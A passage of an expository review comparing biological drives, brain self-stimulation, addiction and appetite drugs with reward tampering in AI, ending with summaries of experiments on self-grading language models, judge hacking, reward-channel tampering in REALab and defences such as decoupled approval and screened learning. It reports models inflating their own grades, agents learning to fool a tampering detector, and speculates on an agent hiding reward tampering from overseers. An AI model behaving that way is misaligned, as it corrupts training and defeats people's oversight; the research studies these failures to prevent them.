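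Drives also depend on how accurately the body senses its own state. When Uchida and colleagues made a simulated animal underestimate its deficit, food became less rewarding and the animal ate less often, even though its set point was the same. They propose this as a possible mechanism for loss of appetite in depression.

### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes extends the distinction between drives and learning to the whole brain, in a theory that an essay in Asterisk explains and largely supports. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, takes up more than 90% of the brain. It produces little of use at birth and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hard-wired. It controls innate reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem. On this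 view, squirrels and people have much the same learning machinery, and squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to deceive each other mainly because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

In this theory, each subsystem has its own senses. Mice, for example, run from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, since it may be a bird. The visual cortex might learn to recognize such shapes, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, so they can't connect those neurons to the escape reflex. The superior colliculus, a separate visual system in the brainstem, has built-in detectors for threats and faces. Evolution thus partly avoided having to connect a fixed reward function to a changing world model, by giving the reward function simple sensors of its own. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, though, separate sensors also strengthen an agent's incentive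 to falsify the reward function's inputs.

Simple sensors can't recognize everything people care about. In the essay's example, a person feels ashamed of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", which work like the detector in his account of compassion. Each learns to predict a different reaction of the Steering Subsystem, so that learned concepts can trigger that reaction.

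Some evidence for the division comes from counting cell types. In the mouse brain, the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that we should expect this if the brain has two such subsystems. A general-purpose learner can grow by copying the same circuit many times, much as engineers add parameters to a neural network. Each innate drive or reflex solves a different problem, so it needs its own circuit. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing and with the contents of the mouth and stomach.

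The cell counts fit the theory, but they don't test the claim that matters most for architectural separation, that learning leaves the Steering Subsystem mostly unchanged. Many of the varied cells control functions such as breathing, so counting them reveals little about how the brain computes reward. Chen and Macosko also took the two-subsystem idea from Byrnes, who helped them while they were writing, so their support isn't fully independent. The Asterisk essay itself calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

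Critics often object that the theory revives the discredited "triune brain", in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Chen and Macosko reply that they divide the brain by what its parts compute, not by how old they are. The earliest vertebrates already had both parts, and even fruit flies have a learning centre. Chen and Macosko also place the drives behind compassion and curiosity in the Steering Subsystem, along with cruder urges.

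Like people's inherited tastes in food, other hard-wired drives can outlast the conditions that made them useful. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants' growing season shifts, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year.

### Where learning reaches the drives

Some rewards depend on things the animal has learned. A young songbird may have an innate urge to copy, but the song it is rewarded for matching is one it memorized from an older bird. It practises thousands of times, and the Asterisk essay describes how the bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals and it performs the song as it has learned it.

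The same is true of taste, to a lesser degree. Duriez and colleagues' model starts with an innate estimate of what a salty taste will do for the body, then corrects it with experience. When a simulated rat can drink both table salt and lithium chloride, its estimate settles at about half the true value of table salt, because lithium chloride tastes the same but supplies no sodium. If it can drink only lithium chloride, the estimate falls almost to zero and it mostly stops drinking. Nobody has yet checked this last prediction in real rats. If the model is right, the set point can be innate while part of the reward calculation is learned.

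Learning also affects hunger neurons directly. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a review, explains that a cue that predicts food can quiet AgRP neurons only after the animal has learned what the cue means. The signal reaches them through the lateral hypothalamus, which also supports this learning. So the hard-wired side of Byrnes's division seems to do some learning of its own. According to *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, situations an animal associates with past hunger can make it eat when it doesn't need food, and signs of danger can keep an animal that needs food from eating.

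A single experience can change an innate appetite. Rats that had only salt water to drink for 24 hours had a markedly weaker appetite for salt afterwards (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014, *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*). A day of dehydration or of very salty food did not have this effect, so neither thirst nor extra salt in the diet fully explains it.

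The strength of drives also changes over a lifetime. Chen and Macosko list puberty, body fat and social dominance among the factors that alter an animal's priorities. They compare these changes to updating variables in a program rather than gradually retraining a neural network. Evolution may have built in these changes. If so, the fixed part of the brain is more like a schedule of objectives than a single objective.

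The circuits behind a drive can also be replaceable. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, but destroying these neurons in newborn mice has little effect on how they eat. The developing brain apparently produces hunger another way. So tracing a drive to one set of neurons does not show that the drive always depends on them.

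The brain may not store set points. The rival "settling point" theory holds that a quantity such as body weight stays roughly constant because opposing influences on it balance out, as the level of a lake depends on how fast water flows in and out. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, because we can describe any such balance as if the body were being pulled toward a set point. That may be enough for predicting behaviour. But when food becomes richer or more plentiful, a settling point would move, whereas a stored target could stay the same. Protecting a settling point would mean controlling everything that affects the balance.

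## How animals and people get around their drives

A drive normally pushes an animal toward something its body needs. But an animal can sometimes get the reward without meeting the need, or ignore the need. People have stimulated their own reward circuits through electrodes, and they take drugs that distort the brain's learning signal. They drink sweet liquids that contain no sugar and inject medicines that weaken hunger, and a few have refused food until they died. These methods bypass the drive at different points, and some work much better than others.

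### Electrodes in the reward circuits

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist who had recently arrived at McGill University, missed the part of a rat's midbrain he was aiming for with an electrode. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) describes how the rat kept returning to the corner of its box where it had received small shocks to the brain. Olds could lead it to another corner within five minutes by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received stimulation halfway along the right arm, and it always stopped there and never went on to the food.

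Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, published their experiments in 1954. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. For three hours, pressing a lever in the rat's box sent current to its brain, and for another 30 minutes pressing it did nothing. Olds and Milner recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They counted the brain site as rewarding if the rat pressed more when the current was on, and as punishing if it pressed less. The first rat to use such a lever pressed about once every five seconds. When Olds switched off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

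Later experiments measured how strong the effect could be. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that when the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When pressing it sent current to the brain, the rate ranged from about 200 presses an hour with the electrode at the front of the brain to 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, tolerating shocks more painful than hungry rats would tolerate for food.

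When the rats ran a maze with stimulation at the end, their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet been stimulated that day, so they must have remembered what was at the end, rather than just repeating a movement that the current forced on them. But stimulation was not irresistible everywhere in the brain. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed a pedal for stimulation 1,000 times an hour in one-hour sessions, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

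The current met none of the rats' bodily needs, so Olds took these results as evidence against the theory that all reward comes from reducing a drive. In terms of Keramati and Gutkin's model, an electrode can apparently supply the reward signal without reducing drive or changing the rule for computing reward. The term "wireheading" comes from electrodes like these.

### A patient who could not stop

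A few people have been in the rats' position. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

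Her doctors described the response as pleasurable, but Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, doubt that it was. When the doctors tested her in the clinic, she described erotic feelings mixed with anxiety and extreme thirst, and Berridge and Kringelbach find no evidence of a distinct sensation of pleasure. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. On their reading, the electrode made her want to stimulate herself again but gave her little pleasure.

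Evidence from rats supports the distinction. Rats' facial reactions show whether they like a taste, much as babies' do. Stimulating the hypothalamus can make rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they don't react to sugar as if it tasted any better, and sometimes react as if it tasted worse. Destroying almost all the dopamine neurons in two major pathways leaves a rat's reactions to sweetness intact.

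Human cases are harder to interpret. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young man known as B-19 a button that stimulated his brain. B-19 pressed it eagerly and protested when Heath's team took it away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure and warmth, but Berridge and Kringelbach note that nobody quoted B-19 as saying it felt good. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who pressed at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. More recently, doctors stimulated the nucleus accumbens of patients with depression, who usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One of them suddenly remarked that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral, and visited it the day after his operation.

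Some electrodes may well produce real pleasure, and Berridge and Kringelbach don't rule it out. But if they are right about most of these cases, wireheading can control an animal's behaviour without giving it anything it enjoys or would choose on reflection. Portenoy's patient seems to have known this when she asked for less access to her own device.

### Drugs and the learning signal

Addictive drugs act on some of the same circuits without surgery. Cocaine blocks the proteins that clear dopamine away after neurons release it, so dopamine lingers. Heroin suppresses the cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, and nicotine excites dopamine neurons directly. If dopamine carries something like the temporal-difference error, these drugs cause the rest of the brain to receive a signal that things have gone better than expected, regardless of what happened.

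In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish worked out what this would do to a learner. Redish assumed that a drug, unlike an ordinary reward, adds a surge, c, that no expectation can cancel:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + c, c)

Suppose c is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the drug brings no other reward now or later. Each dose then raises the estimated value of taking the drug by 0.1. After 100 doses the value is 10 and still rising, whereas the value of a natural reward of 1 would level off at 1. With enough doses, the critic's estimate for the drug exceeds its estimate for any natural reward, even though the drug has not changed any drive.

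Once a tone fully predicts food, rats learn very little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always produces a surprise, as this model claims, rats should learn about the light when cocaine is the reward. In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that they mostly don't. So cocaine can distort the learning signal without generating unlimited surprise, and the simple version of the model is probably wrong.

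*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) puts more weight on wanting than on learning. On this account, addiction makes the brain's wanting system overreact to the drug and its cues, so people feel driven to take something they no longer enjoy or consciously want. In one experiment Berridge cites, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of it and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too low to feel. Similarly, some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling or shopping compulsively when they take drugs that mimic dopamine, and they typically don't report intense pleasure from these activities.

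Even so, most people who try these drugs don't become dependent on them. Using a survey of Americans in the early 1990s, James Anthony and colleagues estimated that about 32% of people who had tried tobacco became dependent on it, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. These figures describe people who chose to try each drug, with the products, prices and laws of the time, so they don't measure how an average person would respond to unlimited access. They do show that some people exposed to a strong artificial reward signal become dependent on it and others don't.

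### Sweetness without sugar

A calorie-free sweetener gives the brain a false signal of calories through taste, without altering its reward circuits. This is the biological counterpart of input tampering. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that similarly misjudging what food will do for the body can lead to overeating.

Mice soon learn to prefer sugar to artificial sweetener. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues gave thirsty mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. At first the mice drank about the same amount of each, but within two days they were drinking almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness learned the same preference, so it didn't depend on the tongue. Sensors in the gut respond to sugar but not to the sweetener, and they signal the brain through the vagus nerve. When the researchers blocked this pathway, the mice no longer learned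 to prefer sugar.

The gut therefore provides a second, slower check on the tongue's signal. The sweetener doesn't become unpleasant, but the animal learns that something else is better. An engineer might copy this by giving a reward function one quick sensor and another that measures the result later, though an agent clever enough to fool the first could eventually try to fool the second.

Animals may also learn to trust sweetness less. In 2008 Susan Swithers and Terry Davidson gave some rats yogurt sweetened with sugar and others yogurt sweetened with saccharin. The saccharin group ate more food overall, gained more weight, and cut back less after a sweet snack. Swithers and Davidson favoured the explanation that sweetness had stopped predicting calories for these rats, so their bodies stopped preparing for calories when they tasted it. The evidence in people is weaker. In trials, people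 who replace sugary drinks with diet ones tend to lose a little weight. Long-term observational studies link sweeteners with weight gain, but people who are already gaining weight may be more likely to choose diet drinks.

### Medicines that weaken hunger

Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. It acts partly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, making people feel full sooner and think about food less. In a large trial, people taking it lost about 15% of their weight over 68 weeks, while people taking a placebo lost about 2%.

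Taking an injection to weaken appetite is closer to editing the reward function than to fooling it. The person uses a learned aim, to be thinner or healthier, to change an innate drive. An agent whose only goal was to eat would refuse the injection, but by the analysis of current-reward optimization, taking it makes sense for a person who judges the change by the learned aim rather than by the appetite it will weaken.

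The change usually lasts only as long as the treatment. In a follow-up to the same trial, people regained about two-thirds of the lost weight in the year after they stopped. A 2026 review by Sam West and colleagues in the *BMJ* estimated that people who stop taking weight-loss drugs return to their original weight in less than two years on average. The medicine seems to suppress the drive without permanently changing whatever the body defends.

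Semaglutide's effects also extend beyond food. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues published a nine-week trial in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. Those who took semaglutide drank less in a laboratory test, craved alcohol less, and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on significantly fewer days. The trial was small and short, but it suggests that a designer who wanted to weaken one drive might find that the same mechanism controls several.

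In another 2025 report, a team at the University of Pennsylvania used electrodes to record activity in the nucleus accumbens of a patient with severe food cravings who was taking tirzepatide, a related drug. For several months the patient had few cravings, and the activity that usually accompanied them was reduced. Both returned after about five months, although the patient was still taking the drug. The report covers only one patient, so it can't show how common this is.

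### Refusing to eat

In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike after 46 to 73 days without food. They had no electrode or drug to suppress their hunger, and they could have eaten at any time.

Hunger strikers often report that the feeling of hunger fades after the first few days, so they may not be resisting a full-strength drive for the whole strike. Other drives may also be helping them. On Byrnes's theory, innate social drives help make ideas such as loyalty and honour motivating. When a prisoner starves for a cause, those drives, acting through concepts he has learned, might be overriding his hunger. In either case, nobody could have predicted what the ten men would do just from knowing that their hunger circuits worked.

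Anorexia nervosa seems similar, in that fear of gaining weight overrides hunger, but researchers disagree about what causes it. Timothy Walsh and others argue that dieting begins as a deliberate choice and becomes a habit. A 2015 brain-imaging study that Walsh worked on linked the food choices of people with anorexia to activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits. A large 2019 genetic study found that the risk of anorexia overlaps with metabolic traits as well as psychiatric ones, which suggests that metabolism is part of the cause.

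Rats can develop something similar to anorexia. If researchers feed them for only an hour or two a day and give them a running wheel, many run more and more, eat too little and starve unless someone intervenes. Rats on the same feeding schedule without a wheel usually adapt. Rats have no beliefs about thinness, so this kind of self-starvation doesn't require a learned ideal, though one may matter a great deal in people. The drive to eat may therefore have changed in people with anorexia, which makes anorexia weaker evidence than a hunger strike for the claim that learned aims can defeat a healthy drive.

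### Stable drives and varied lives

People who have spent fifty years learning new skills and forming new attitudes still want water on a hot day. Most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits, even when they know that drugs could do it, and Byrnes's "finders keepers" effect may help explain why. His example in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* is a child who learns to want candy long before learning that candy works by causing certain signals in the brain.

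That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a similar agent, but people's circumstances have made restraint much easier. Drugs cost money, carry legal penalties and upset people's families, and hardly anyone has ever been able to stimulate their own brain directly, as Olds's rats could. Portenoy's patient could do so easily, and she was unable to stop.

People have also found new ways around their drives much faster than the drives could evolve. Chemists isolated cocaine around 1860 and discovered saccharin in 1879. Electrodes followed in the 1950s, the contraceptive pill around 1960 and semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. Contraception lets people satisfy their sexual drive without reproducing, although the drive evolved because it led to reproduction. Few people regard this as a malfunction, because they judge it by their own values.

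People with broadly similar drives come to hold very different values. One hungry person steals bread, another keeps a religious fast, and a third opens a restaurant. Differences in their drives may explain some of this variety, but hunger strikers presumably have much the same hunger drive as their guards. The biological evidence supports the claim that a partly protected reward system can last a lifetime, but it gives much less support to the claim that such a system fixes what a person will come to care about.

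### What software could do that people cannot

People have only crude tools for altering their own brains. Olds estimated that his electrodes stimulated cells out to at least half a millimetre from the tip, an area containing a great many neurons. The current that gave Portenoy's patient erotic sensations also weakened and numbed the left side of her body, and she had several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. A software agent with access to its own reward signal might only have to change a number, with no side effects to deter it.

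Such an agent might also be able to copy itself. With enough access, it could test a change on a copy, see how the copy's values changed, and keep only the changes it approved of by its present values. A person who wonders what heroin would do to their values cannot try it on a duplicate, or restore yesterday's brain if the experiment goes badly. The agent could therefore be much better than any person at preserving its aims, good or bad.

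Its designers would have the same advantages if they kept control of the system. They could save a version from before each round of training, run it in thousands of test situations, and go back to it if something went wrong. Parents and doctors can't edit a person's desires directly, but Byrnes suggests that designers with good enough tools for reading the system's thoughts could do this, without using rewards, to make it welcome correction.

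The body also sets limits that software may lack. Olds's most persistent rat eventually fell asleep, and an animal that never stops to eat will die. Self-neglect tends to be visible to other people, as it was in Portenoy's patient. A program that has taken control of its reward signal needs no food or sleep, and it could keep doing its ordinary work well enough that nobody inspects it.

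## Experiments that vary the agent's control over its reward

A language model that grades its own answers can raise its reward just by writing a higher number. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests whether models learn to do this by training two fairly small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarized news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of one task.

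The runs differed in where the reward came from:

| Condition | What the model writes | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An outside score |
| Honest | An answer and a grade for it | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade for it | The model's own grade |

### Why inflating the grade pays

Africa and Ting first prove that an ideal agent in the selfgrade condition would cheat. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that one action always produces an observed reward of 1, that the agent can take this action in any situation, and that honest work earns at most r_task per step on average, where r_task is below 1. An agent that cheats at every step collects

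1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the most that any agent can get. If the agent instead works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best, it gets at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), so cheating is better by at least 1 − r_task. For example, if honest work earns at most 0.2 and γ is 0.9, cheating is worth 10 and starting with an honest step is worth at most 9.2. The difference of 0.8 doesn't depend on γ, so making the agent more short-sighted would not remove the incentive to cheat. This is like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that the agent already has the box and knows it exists.

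The lemma describes the best policy, and 500 rounds of training might not find it. On summarization, Llama came close. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, both were about 0.20. (Accuracy here is a measure of overlap with a reference summary, so 0.05 doesn't mean that one summary in twenty was right.)

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the model's average grade minus its average accuracy. On summarization, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward (the selfgrade condition) and 0.55 when training ignored the grade (the honest condition). The model therefore overrated its summaries even when the grade did not affect its reward, and control over the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic,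 where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

Mistral still answered 75% of its arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and cheating as two sources of reward that add up. But in the selfgrade condition, a correct answer doesn't increase the reward. Mistral may already have been able to do single-digit arithmetic, and training may not have changed that. The training rule compares each reward with a running average of recent ones, so once nearly every grade is close to 1, training has little effect on the answers.

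The honest and selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so the extra inflation must come from the grade's control over the reward, not from the request for a grade. The cause of the low accuracy is less clear, because the selfgrade condition also removes the outside score, which was the only training signal for summarizing.

The experiment cannot show what larger models would do, either. They might resist inflating their grades, or do it more subtly. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people release it, even if the grades had no effect on its reward. Moving the reward outside the model would not prevent this kind of inflation.

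How easily a model cheats also depends on what the cheating involves. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was the only model of its size that didn't learn to exploit a faulty outside reward, even after training on examples that included some cheating. Models rarely rewrite the reward function itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, reports that they did so less than 1% of the time in an Anthropic experiment. It notes that further training against gaming and harmful behaviour did not eliminate the tampering, but that the sequence of tasks leading up to it was artificial.

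### Frozen and changing judges

A model's own judgment can also set its reward less directly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. Early in training, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On a set of 17,398 difficult problems, however, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward shot up, because the model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem.

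In one example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had to work out how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

Shafayat and colleagues then ran something close to a direct test of separation. Before training, they stored the original model's most common answer to each problem, and during training they rewarded the model for matching those answers. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had with live voting. The stored answers came from the same model and included its mistakes, but training could no longer change them.

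He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why live voting feeds on itself. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, training on that vote pushes p toward

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64 and then to 0.83. The formula contains nothing about whether the majority is right. When the researchers trained a model on 25 single problems with a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the rest, it just became surer of what it already thought.

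He et al. tested five rewards based on how much a model's answers agree with each other or how confident the model is. Performance rose and then fell with all five, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer was safe, but on 512 or more the model always ended up gaming the reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces such collapses to a shared change that many problems push the model toward. Removing this change prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly examines whether the errors in a batch of votes have something in common, to explain when voting can replace outside verification.

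Self-assessment can work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. gave models puzzles in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target, and rewarded the models based on their own checks of their answers. Around step 200, the models began to exploit these checks, but the checks then became more accurate again and true performance kept rising.

A separate judge can still be unreliable. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against a frozen language model that judged answers without a reference solution. The trained models learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and they became no better at the task.

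How a judge checks answers can matter more than whether it is independent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on its own judgements of its answers to school maths problems. In three of five runs the pass rate rose, in one case from 65% to 81%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. A different model shown the answers from that run accepted 62% of the wrong ones, up from 35% before training. When the reward instead came from a model that solved each problem without seeing the answer it was judging, that model accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. This kept the pass rate from inflating, but accuracy did not improve in the one round of training tested.

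### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) studies what a designer can do when the agent can influence every channel that carries feedback. The experiments use REALab, a simulated world by Kumar and colleagues that stores the reward in the positions of two movable blocks. Agents collect small apples worth 1 each and can then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode. The standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.

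The proposed remedy first replaces reward with approval. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries only to get the highest score at each step. In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks the supervisor to score another, which it picks independently using the same policy. It learns only from the score for the second action.

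Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor gives 1 for picking apples and 0 for carrying a block, and that carrying a block adds 100 to whatever feedback arrives:

| What the agent does | Feedback on picking apples | Feedback on carrying a block |
|---|---|---|
| Picks apples | 1 | 0 |
| Carries a block | 101 | 100 |

An agent that always asks about its current action sees only the 1 and the 100, so it learns to carry blocks. An agent that chooses its question separately sees all four numbers. Asking about apples brings 1 more than asking about blocks, whatever the agent is doing, so it learns to pick apples.

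The proof for one version of the method follows the same reasoning. Let d be the supervisor's true score for the action k that the agent asks about, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the adjustment that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(d + c) × g(k)] = E[d × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The last term factors into two averages because the agent chooses its action and its question independently. The average of g(k) is 0, since reinforcing every action in proportion to how often the agent picks it leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The tampering term is therefore 0, and on average the agent learns as if its feedback were accurate.

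Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval, before any decoupling. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't cross a room to reach a block, although it grabs one nearby. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate for an agent whose reward channel was secure and which had nothing to gain by touching the blocks.

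The detector was a neural network that had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent. An agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling requires tampering to change the feedback on every possible action by the same amount, which is a demanding condition. An assistant that persuades its user to approve of one particular thing, such as addictive games, breaks this condition. The experiment also relied on a very good supervisor, since the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Each result is an average of only two runs.

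*MONA* (2025) also combines approval with a short horizon, to prevent tricks that take several steps. In a task that *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces, an agent can block a camera and then score twice. If the agent learns only from its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, the later reward doesn't teach it to block the camera. It could still learn a trick that earns reward in one step.

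### Screening new experiences

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) use an agent's own evaluator to protect it from a faulty outside reward. This is the reverse of Africa and Ting's experiment, where an outside reward protects the model from the effects of its own grades. They turn the theory of current-reward optimization into a working algorithm for agents that have to learn what is rewarding. The agent treats each new experience as a possible change to its values and decides whether to learn from it.

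Before meeting the faulty reward, the agent trains on experiences that contain no cheating. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a critic. It then handles each new experience as follows:

1. It compares the reward it received with the reward it predicted. If they are close, it accepts the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself. One trains with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates (5,000 in a typical gridworld).
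3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting points and scores them with its present reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If that copy scores lower, the agent discards the experience and starts a new episode.

The score for a run of n steps is

Σ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, aₙ), summed from t = 0 to n − 1

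where R̂ is the reward model's prediction and Q̂ is the critic's estimate of everything that follows.

In one gridworld, the agent should move a box upward by stepping on an up arrow. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5 points, but an agent that keeps returning to it also keeps stepping on a down arrow, which moves the box the wrong way. When the agent first receives the 5 points, it predicts the policy it would learn from them. Its current evaluator gives that policy a low score because it pushes the box down, so the agent rejects the experience. In another version, the agent can collect the 5 points while moving the box upward. There it accepts the experience, so it doesn't reject every surprising reward.

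The forecast has to extend far enough ahead. The check was unreliable when Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, because the agent's behaviour changed only once its critic had begun to rate cheating more highly. By then, the evaluator rated the change favourably.

### Seven tasks and a frozen rival

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. One gridworld was a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where a switch changed the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Another penalized the agent for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor was present. One of the robots, an arm, could earn 50 points by holding its tip in one small region for 15 frames, as if pressing a hidden button. A four-legged robot could confuse its sensors by stamping hard while running fast.

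The ordinary learners exploited these faults. The screened agents ended up performing about as well on all seven tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Screening made the robots' training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

A simpler design did nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent keep learning from its predictions, with no screening and no further use of the outside reward. This design is close to architectural separation with a learned objective. It matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but it failed badly on the supervisor task, where nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward. In one run with the four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted reward rose far above what it could actually earn.

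So screening helped most where the frozen objective was inaccurate, though it also relies on a learned evaluator. Opryshko and colleagues prove how much harm an inaccurate evaluator can allow. Let J₊ and J₀ be the true returns of the policies with and without the new experience, let Ĵ₊ and Ĵ₀ be the evaluator's estimates, and suppose that neither estimate is wrong by more than ε. If the agent accepts the experience, then Ĵ₊ ≥ Ĵ₀, and therefore

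J₊ ≥ Ĵ₊ − ε ≥ Ĵ₀ − ε ≥ J₀ − 2ε

For example, suppose ε is 3 and the true return is 15 without the experience and 10 with it. The evaluator might estimate these as 12 and 13 and wrongly accept the experience. The agent would lose 5, and it could never lose more than 2ε, or 6, from a wrong acceptance. Similarly, the agent never rejects an experience that would improve its true return by more than 2ε.

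The bound covers only one decision, but an agent makes many, and its evaluator keeps changing. The bound's ε is also measured against the reward the designer intended, so if the evaluator gets the task badly wrong, ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

### Clean data and an accurate world model

The evaluator depends on its early training. With no clean data, the screened agent in the box task cheated like the ordinary one. After 300 training steps on clean data, it avoided cheating in every run. For the robots, random movement supplied clean data because it rarely triggered the faults. It would soon have triggered them in the gridworlds, so the researchers built safe versions in which cheating was impossible, which designers can do only for faults that are already known.

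The agent also needs to predict what its two future selves would do. In most of the experiments, it did this with the real simulator. A learned world model worked just as well in the box task, but Opryshko and colleagues did not test one in the other experiments.

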